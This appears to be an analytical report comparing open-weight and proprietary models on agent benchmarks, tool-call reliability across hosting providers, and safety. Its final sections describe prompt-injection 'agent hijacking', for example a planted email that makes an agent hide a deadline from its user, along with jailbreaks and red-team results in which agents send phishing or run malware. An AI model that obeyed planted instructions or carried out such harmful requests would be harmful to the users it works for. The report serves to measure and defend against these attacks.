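MCP-Atlas no longer separates these models, since their scores are within 2.1 points of each other and changing the judge model can move a score by more than that. On the other two tests, Toolathlon and AutomationBench, GLM-5.2 is far behind, while Kimi K3 keeps up with the proprietary models. Toolathlon has far more tools, 604 in its original version, and checks the results with scripts instead of a language model. AutomationBench simulates business software and sets rules that the agent must not break.

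The developer reported these figures for its own model, but Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked Kimi K3 first that month on its version of AutomationBench, with 53%. This version measures the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes, so its percentages are higher. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had overtaken Kimi K3 with 78%.

### An unfamiliar task: editing another model's weights

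Many developers now train their models on office work and programming. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tests agents on work that models have probably been trained on much less. In its benchmark, OpenWSP, an agent must examine or change the weights of a small language model directly, without the gradients that training normally uses.

An agent might have to work out which of two nearly identical models contains a hidden backdoor, or make a small model predict "violin" after "ladder" without changing anything else. Other tasks involve teaching the small model a skill, such as writing database queries or calling tools. The agent can only run Python code, query the small model or submit its answer, and some tasks allow up to 150 replies, so the benchmark tests sustained work much more than choosing between tools. A score of 0 means no better than a baseline,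 and 100 means a perfect result.

| Agent | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.0 | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6 | $4.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.7 | $1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 29.0 | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.9 | $0.03 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight)** | 7.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.8 | $0.01 |
| **MiniMax-M2.7 (open-weight)** | 4.5 | $0.18 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight)** | 4.4 | $0.06 |
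| **Inkling 2 Mini (open-weight)** | 4.1 | — |

The gap between 51.0 and 7.5 is large, but the comparison didn't include the largest open-weight models. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek had already retired from its own service, has 284 billion. Each open model ran on one to four H100 GPUs, which normally have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than four of those GPUs can hold.

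It is fairer to compare Qwen3.8-27B with the smaller proprietary models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which scored about the same. OpenWSP therefore shows that small models, both open-weight and proprietary, are poor at long tasks with many tools. How well Kimi K3.1 Pro would do is unknown.

The small models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 5.5 returned the model it was given to edit unchanged in 67% of its editing runs, not counting runs that Anthropic's safety filter stopped. The open-weight models wrote at least as many replies as the strongest agents but achieved little. MiniMax-M2.7 made changes in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored 0. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as much text as GPT-6.1 Sol and cost more per run. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding programs while the open ones used a plain chat connection, which may account for some of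 the difference.

### The newest models on Artificial Analysis's indexes

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, which covers more than tool use. In its April report, *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in version 5 of the index, released on 27 October, and the gap grew to 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that people could download, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 32, below the small proprietary Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

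Version 5 draws 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on directly. The individual results don't consistently support the conclusion that keeping these tests private exposed weaknesses in the open-weight models.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best proprietary model | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | No |
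| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 45% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (varied computer tasks) | 67% | Below 67% | No |

The two widest gaps are on tests that Artificial Analysis doesn't label as private. Both were new to the index and require specialist knowledge, which probably explains part of the change. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent carries out long jobs by typing commands, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every proprietary model. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code, the best open-weight score was 28%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.

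Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on 3 December using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for tracking progress over time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, the highest of any public model, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Ergo, whose weights Amazon had released two days earlier, scored 323, the highest of any American open-weight model.

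### How many months behind?

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so researchers often ask how long ago a proprietary model reached the open-weight model's level. Their estimates range from two to seven months, largely because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), uses an earlier version of the Intelligence Index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combine four agent benchmarks, including τ³-Banking, into one composite. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) relies on experience instead of a score, and asks when an open-weight model first worked well as a general agent inside a coding program.

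| Estimate | Open-weight model | Level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | The best on each day from January to May 2026 | The leader at an earlier date | 4 months on average |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
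| Lambert | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 days |

GLM-5.2 appears three times, with lags from 3.4 months to almost seven. On the Intelligence Index it equalled GPT-5.4, which was then about three months old. Lambert compares it with the much older Claude Opus 4.5, the model that set the standard for useful coding agents. Cloutier and colleagues also start from Claude Opus 4.5, but on their benchmarks Kimi K2.6 had already overtaken it two months before GLM-5.2 came out. Lambert thinks no open-weight model before GLM-5.2 felt right in use, and so doesn't count Kimi K2.6.

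Epoch AI's four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so its researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months, close to Lambert's figure.

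The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by one day each day and shrinks only when a better open-weight model comes out, which had not happened by then. An estimate made on release day therefore gives the lag at its lowest, whereas Epoch AI averages over every day in its period.

Estimates of the trend also differ. Epoch AI found that the average lag had grown slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models have been catching up about twice as fast in each new era of AI, from early chatbots to reasoning models and then agents. They measure how long open-weight models take to match the first leading model of an era, so newer proprietary models released in quick succession don't increase the measured lag.

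The lag also varies by skill. On computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### Do open-weight models look better on tests than in use?

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because, it says, their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues describe how any developer could do this by building practice environments that closely resemble a benchmark's tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's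 better products around the model. Moonshot AI itself concedes that Kimi K3 is noticeably less satisfying to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

On MCP-Atlas, the three open-weight models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the private half of the tasks than on the public half, while OpenAI's models scored 8.4 points lower. Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the private half. This is some evidence that open-weight models don't depend more on public tests, since greater dependence would probably show up as a larger drop. Bandi and colleagues caution that this compares only a few models and doesn't show that any of them had memorised the public tasks.

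The reception of GLM-5.2 is the best counterexample from actual use. Lambert ran it in Claude Code to prepare teaching material and found that it worked well immediately, apart from small annoyances such as having to clear the conversation after the program tried to send the model an image and the session broke. Other researchers and developers were just as enthusiastic. The chief executive of Vercel, a web-development company, was "almost shocked" by how well it wrote code. Lambert, who is wary of benchmarks, gives more weight to such reactions and says that DeepSeek-R1 was the only other open-weight model to draw a comparable one.

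Lambert was writing just six days after the weights came out, though, and most of the comments were about programming. The praise also doesn't contradict those who prefer Claude Fable 5. Lambert claims that GLM-5.2 had reached the standard of Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, and a model can be good enough for serious work even if a newer one is better.

Success in programming may not carry over to other work either. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as the leading proprietary models on AutomationBench and failed almost three quarters of the tasks in τ³-Banking. A company that wants a customer support agent should test GLM-5.2 on its own cases before relying on what programmers say about it.

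## Why does the same open model call tools well on one server and badly on another?

Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI sent the same requests to several hosts of Kimi K2-0905, an updated version of Kimi K2. All of the model's tool calls at Fireworks fitted the tool's schema, compared with 72% at Together. Since both ran the same model, most of the difference probably came from how they ran it.

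### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

The most detailed account of such a problem appeared on vLLM's website. An engineer who contributes to the project tried to match Moonshot AI's own service on 4,000 test requests. The first attempt produced 218 valid calls, about a sixth as many as that service produced.

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
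| Replies that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 0 | 30 | 318 |

Most of the missing calls happened because vLLM wasn't passing a setting called `add_generation_prompt` to Kimi K2's chat template. The template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only when it receives that setting. Without the marker, the prompt stopped right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

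The engineer found this by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem lay in how vLLM used the template rather than in the weights. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the settings that a template function names explicitly. Kimi K2's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Moonshot AI fixed the problem by naming the setting in the model's files.

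The next fault involved empty messages. When a model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, the text of its message is empty. vLLM converts message text into a list of parts, so an empty message became this:

```python
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

Kimi K2's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt unchanged. This put a fragment of code in front of the model's earlier tool calls, which was enough to disrupt its output. Moonshot AI changed the template to accept both text and lists.

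The last fault was in how vLLM's parser read call IDs. Kimi K2's IDs should look like `functions.search:2`, and the parser found the function's name by splitting the ID at the full stop and then at the colon. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead. With no full stop to split at, the parser hit an error and discarded the whole call, even though it contained the function's name and arguments. The model tended to make this mistake when the conversation contained IDs from other systems, so Moonshot AI recommends rewriting those IDs first, as its own service does. Repairing the prompts also made malformed IDs rarer.

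None of these fixes touched the weights, yet the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold.

### Calling at the right time and calling correctly

The engineer used Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which compares a host with Moonshot AI's own service in two ways. Trigger agreement measures whether the model calls a tool for the same requests on both services. Schema accuracy is the share of its tool calls that match the schema.

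Trigger agreement is an F1 score, which penalises both extra calls and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × requests where both called a tool / (host's calls + Moonshot AI's calls)

The figures for vLLM after the fixes imply that Moonshot AI's service made 1,274 calls in the run used for comparison, and that both called a tool on about 1,086 requests. That gives

2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274) = 83.6%

vLLM was already about as close to Moonshot AI's service as it could get, even though its score looks mediocre. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it doesn't always make the same choice twice, even on the same service. Compared with itself over repeated runs, Moonshot AI's service scored 84% on average and 82.7% at worst.

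Schema accuracy, however, was 76.0%, compared with Moonshot AI's 100%. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't list. For example, if the conversation included an earlier call to an image generator, `img_gen`, the model might call it again.

On Moonshot AI's own service, the Enforcer blocks such calls. The perfect score therefore reflects the service as well as the model, which is presumably just as prone to call `img_gen` wherever it runs. With that name blocked, the model may instead call a search tool when it should have told the user that it can't make images, and that call would count as valid.

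### Results by host

Moonshot AI's published results for other hosts date from 15 November 2025 and cover two models, Kimi K2-0905 and the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives schema accuracy. An asterisk marks trigger agreement below the minimum Moonshot AI considers acceptable (73% for K2 Thinking and 80% for K2-0905). vLLM and SGLang are serving programs, not hosts.

| Host or program | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
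|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Infinigence | 99.9% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5%* | 100% |
| GMICloud | 96.0% | — |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Parasail | 87.1% | — |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Google Vertex | 85.8% | — |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1%* | 96.7% |
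| Groq | — | 100%* |
| Nebius | — | 84.5%* |
| Volc | — | 72.9% |
| Baseten | — | 72.5% |

The K2-0905 results fall into two clusters. Apart from Moonshot AI itself, seven deployments scored between 96% and 100%, six scored between 71% and 77%, and only Nebius scored in between. This split suggests a feature that some hosts have and others lack. Constrained decoding is the obvious candidate, since plain vLLM and plain SGLang are both in the lower cluster. Moonshot AI advises all hosts to use it but doesn't say which ones do.

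A provider's good result with one model is weak evidence of how it will do with another. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with K2-0905 but 13% with K2 Thinking on the same day, while AtlasCloud did far better with K2 Thinking.

Groq's results show why the verifier needs to measure both call validity and trigger agreement. All 1,042 of its calls were valid, but its trigger agreement was only 69.5%, which means it made a call on about 805 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot AI's service did. Chutes had the opposite problem with K2 Thinking. It made 3,657 calls, nearly twice as many as Moonshot AI, calling a tool on almost all the requests that needed one and on about 1,750 others.

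The test has some limitations. Trigger agreement doesn't account for which tool the model chose, and neither measure covers whether the arguments make sense. Moonshot AI also corrected the old call IDs in the test requests, so a host that forgets to rewrite IDs could pass and still fail on a customer's real conversations. Moonshot AI is judging its competitors against its own service, but outsiders can repeat much of the work because Moonshot AI has published half of the requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays 2,000 of them against any host.

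Moonshot AI has since replaced this test with the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many strange scores for K2 Thinking came from hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens, so the new verifier checks those settings first. It keeps the tool-call test and adds others, including long mathematics problems that can expose damage from storing the weights at lower precision. Moonshot AI promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for the company's own service.

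### Does vLLM have an Enforcer now?

It does, but in ordinary use someone has to switch it on.

A server can't force a model's whole reply into the format of a tool call, because the model must remain free to answer in prose. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a paper on the constrained decoding library XGrammar, describes the solution that vLLM and SGLang have both adopted. The server doesn't constrain the text until the model writes the marker that opens a tool call. It then allows only the offered tools and, if required, only arguments that fit their schemas. In MLC's tests on simple and parallel calls from an earlier version of BFCL, this raised schema accuracy to 100% for all four models. The models also got more answers right, especially the smaller ones.

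vLLM took a while to get there. In January 2026, mgoin (2026), in *Initial structural_tag support for tool calling*, proposed a first version, but left it off for requests where the model decides whether to call a tool, because it broke existing tests. The documentation for vLLM 0.23 still warned that the server accepted a tool's `strict` setting and then ignored it. By August, vLLM's documentation described a working version. If a developer marks at least one tool as strict, vLLM constrains the calls. Otherwise, the model writes freely and the parser extracts whatever it can. Developers can also require a call, in which case vLLM always applies a constraint.

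The default was the same in vLLM's code in November, although whoever runs the server can now enforce stricter rules for everyone. That code includes a grammar for Kimi K3. If a tool has required arguments, the grammar requires at least one argument but doesn't check that the required ones are there. It would accept a call to `get_weather` that gave the unit but left out the city.

NVIDIA made the opposite choice in Dynamo, its software for running vLLM, SGLang and similar programs at scale. According to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, Dynamo constrains tool calls by default and supports Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. So the same model can be able to call a nonexistent tool on one host but not on another, even when both hosts run vLLM.

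### When the constraint itself is wrong

Constrained decoding causes faults of its own when the server's grammar doesn't match the format the model normally uses. In May 2026, alexeldeib (2026), a contributor to vLLM, reported that when a request to Kimi K2.6 required a tool call, vLLM could push the model towards generic JSON while its Kimi parser looked for Kimi's own markers. The report includes six failures from one host, Weights & Biases. In two of them, the request required a call to a named function, but the reply ended without one. In three others, the request forbade tool calls, but the model made one anyway. The proposed fix didn't address this separate fault.

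A reviewer then pointed out that the new grammar in the fix did not allow the spaces that Kimi K2.6 often puts between markers. Forbidding them would have forced the model to write text slightly different from its training data, so alexeldeib agreed to allow them.

In *tool_choice*, a July 2026 bug report on Hugging Face, a user required GLM-5.2 to call a tool on vLLM 0.24.0. The grammar constraining the model's output did not allow special tokens that GLM-5.2 normally generates. Some requests crashed, and others with more complex tools hung indefinitely. A benchmark would probably have recorded both as failures by GLM-5.2.

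### The "Constraint Tax": asking for tools and a fixed format together

Developers often also want the final answer in a fixed format that another program can read. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) found that requiring a fixed format while offering tools can stop an open-weight model from calling any tools.

They noticed the problem in an agent that handles enquiries from foreign buyers. In their main test, the agent had to analyse a lighting importer's request for 2,000 reels of LED strip. Its instructions were to search the web for the company and look up industry standards, and its answer had to be a JSON object with four fields. They ran each model five times with only the tools, five times with only the JSON format, and five times with both.

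| Model | Called a tool: tools only | Called a tool: tools and format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SGLang and on vLLM | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% |

The replies were still in a format that a program would accept. gpt-oss-20b tended to return the right fields with nothing useful in them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results" without running a search. Some replies included a field indicating that a search was needed.

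Li and colleagues traced the cause through SGLang's code to constrained decoding, which the server applies to the whole reply. A JSON object has to begin with a curly bracket, but Qwen's tool calls begin with an angle bracket, so the model can't start one. (Li and colleagues say that an angle bracket can never appear in valid JSON. It can, inside quoted text, but a tool call written there would just be part of the answer.)

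Prompting the model to use tools, setting the server to require a call, and fine-tuning the model on up to 6,000 examples all failed because the server sets the probability of a tool call to zero after the model computes it. This happens even if training raises that probability to 99%.

Running the model twice did work. On the first pass it had its tools but no required format, and on the second it had the tool results and the format but no tools. The agent went from never calling a tool to always calling one, and its answers stayed valid. This method requires an extra run of the model with a longer prompt. Dynamo now also has an option, off by default, that lets the model choose between a tool call and an answer in the required format.

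Li and colleagues warn that the table shows a difference among the models they tested, not a general weakness of open-weight models. They tested only one proprietary model and can't see how OpenAI's service enforces formats. The service may use a grammar that leaves room for tool calls, or no grammar at all.

The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that called a tool 45% of the time would still make no calls in five runs about one time in 20. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more than 200 further requests gave the same result, which is conclusive for that model and setup. The problem appeared on both SGLang and vLLM, and Li and colleagues argue from this that it lies partly in the models. But both programs were using XGrammar, so the servers could still share a fault. The token masking is enough to explain the missing calls, at least for the Qwen format that Li and colleagues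 traced.

### Comparing models through third-party hosts

Testers normally use a proprietary model through a service its owner built for it. They may use an open-weight model through any of a dozen hosts, and the faults described here mostly make it look worse. Someone who benchmarked Kimi K2 on the first vLLM setup would have concluded that it rarely uses tools. If a task needs five calls and the harness stops after an invalid one, an agent with 76% schema accuracy and independent errors would complete all five calls only 25% of the time. At SiliconFlow's 99.8%, it would complete them about 99% of the time.

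Scores from a developer's own service show what a model can do when everything around it works, so they are the right basis for comparing models. But they don't show what a company will get if it downloads the weights or picks the cheapest host. When Moonshot AI reports results for Kimi K3 from its own service, a customer of another host should treat them as a target to test that host against.

A result from a third-party host is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers name the host, the date and the sampling settings, and say whether strict mode was on. If they ran the model themselves, the server and chat template versions matter just as much. Kimi K2's template, for example, changed while its weights stayed the same. Testers who use OpenRouter should also fix the host in each request, as in Moonshot AI's instructions, so that one score doesn't combine results from several deployments.

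Keeping the raw output also helps. If the missing call appears in the reply as ordinary text, the parser has probably failed. If the model never began a call, the prompt or a constraint may be the cause, and running the same request without the required format is a quick way to find out. If the problem persists, the engineer who debugged Kimi K2 recommends also checking the exact tokens that reached the model.

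## How well do they refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions?

A chatbot that complies with a harmful request only writes text, which someone still has to act on. An agent can carry out the request itself, for example by sending an email or deleting files. Its tools also bring in text from strangers, which may include instructions aimed at the agent.

In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and one of the emails is fake marketing that contains instructions for the agent. If the attack works, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and gives the user a reply that looks normal.

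The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls attacks that use planted instructions "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. These attacks are possible because the chat template puts the user's request and the tool's result into the same text, and the model has to learn in training to obey only the request.

Testers therefore measure two rates: the share of a malicious user's harmful requests that the agent carries out, and the share of planted instructions that it obeys while working for an innocent user. Lower is better for both. An agent that fails at every task would score 0% on both, so the results mean little without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

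### Open and proprietary models in the same harness

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal. Software checked this by inspecting the service afterwards, for example to see whether money had moved. The table covers 1,878 harmful requests, 1,998 cases with planted instructions and 2,806 ordinary tasks.

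| Harness | Model | Harmful requests carried out | Planted instructions obeyed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | **gpt-oss-120b (open-weight)** | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | **DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight)** | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
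| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |

These rates are high because the attacks were sophisticated. When Chen and colleagues simply stated the harmful goals, almost all the agents refused.

gpt-oss-120b looks safer than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in the same harness, but this is misleading. Chen and colleagues say that it went along with most attacks and often failed to finish them. It completed a larger share of the harmful requests than of the ordinary tasks, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. The attacks were also ones that had already worked on GPT-5.1 in this harness, so they probably work unusually well on its close relatives.

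Comparing the models only in areas where gpt-oss-120b was reasonably competent gives mixed results. On telecom tasks, it completed 65.0% of the ordinary work, close to GPT-5.4's 71.8%, but obeyed 53.1% of planted instructions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4. On file-management tasks, it completed 61.7% of the ordinary work, carried out 70.0% of harmful requests and obeyed 32.8% of planted instructions. GPT-5.4 did worse on both safety measures, carrying out 84.0% of harmful requests and obeying 37.5% of planted instructions.

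The comparison in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is easier to interpret because all three models were good at ordinary tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out about twice as many harmful requests as GPT-5.5 and followed more than twice as many planted instructions. The gap was especially large for attacks placed in a tool's description, which succeeded 64% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 21% against GPT-5.5. Anyone who connects an agent to a stranger's MCP server can be exposed to such attacks, because the server supplies the tool descriptions.

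The harness made about as much difference as the model. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's harness to OpenClaw cut the share of harmful requests it carried out by 20 points and lowered its score on ordinary tasks by only two. In OpenAI's and Google's harnesses, agents often made the harmful tool call first and refused afterwards, which a test that scored only the final reply would count as a refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect that these harnesses lead models to send several calls at once, before evaluating what each will do.

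### A competition with 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Every model failed at least once. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate of any model.

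These percentages depend on how skilled each model's attackers were, so the researchers also replayed a fixed set of up to 2,679 successful attacks against every model.

| Model | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3-VL-235B (open-weight)** | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight)** | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

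The open-weight models were generally weaker, but who trained a model mattered more than whether its weights were public. Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 1 Premier are both proprietary, yet the gap between their scores is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst scores in the table.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The most widely quoted evidence against open-weight agents is NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In its tests, agents using DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading US models to follow malicious planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with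 8% for the US models.

The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so it is partly promotion. It compares models by country rather than by whether their weights are open, and the US models evaluated included the open-weight gpt-oss.

CAISI's results for a newer Chinese model were much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, though they tried only one harmful task. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the proprietary US ones.

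GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it tools and ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for a web browser's software, it never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request isn't worded maliciously.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best US models completed the attack more often, but Kimi K3's refusals still matter because it can complete such an attack at all. The study didn't test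 hijacking, and neither did CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

### A model's refusals and the filters around it

Some safeguards are part of the model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate programs that block dangerous requests or outputs. Like the format enforcement on Moonshot AI's service, these programs don't normally come with a downloaded model.

Suppose two models each carry out 20% of harmful requests, but one runs behind a filter that stops three quarters of those. Its users will see a rate of 5%, even though the models themselves comply equally often.

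In its refusal and hijacking tests, CAISI left the filters on for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models, as they are for the public. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no added filters. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a proprietary service and a downloaded model with no added filters, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. CAISI also warns that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

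### Newer open-weight models

gpt-oss came out in August 2025 and is a poor stand-in for current open-weight models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares it with much newer ones in a single harness.

In the harmful-request test, a language model played a user who began with a legitimate task and then pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. Another model judged the result, and even a practical step towards the goal could count as a failure. The planted-instruction results in the table come from 949 runs per model. The last column shows the results when the agent's prompt included a short policy to treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user.

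| Model | Harmful requests carried out | Planted instructions obeyed | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 14.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 37.0% | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7% | 17.9% | 0.5% |

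Some developers have quickly reduced the share of harmful requests their models carry out. The share fell from 52.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in April 2026 to 4.4% for V4.1-Flash in September, and from 23.3% for Kimi K2.6 to 7.0% for Kimi K3. It fell by more than half between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Newer models don't always do better, though, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is eight months newer than gpt-oss-120b and did slightly worse on harmful requests.

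In Reflection's tests, how often a model refused harmful requests in conversation was a poor guide to how often it refused them as an agent. On the 11 types of harm tested both ways, gpt-oss-120b refused or redirected about 85% of harmful requests in conversation, compared with 77% for Kimi K3 and 71% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the models had tools, the order reversed, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doing best and gpt-oss-120b worst.

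Reflection used the same attack message for every model, so the zeros for planted instructions may not hold against other attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed 0.9% of planted instructions in Reflection's test but 41.7% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used many elaborate attacks. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan to attack Beam with software that adapted its attempts. Single hijacking attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

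Reflection competes with the developers whose models it tested, although it reports that several of those models beat its own on these tests. A larger limitation is that it tested no proprietary models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may be as resistant as the best Claude models, but nobody has shown this by running them all against the same adaptive attacks.

### What the deployer can add or remove

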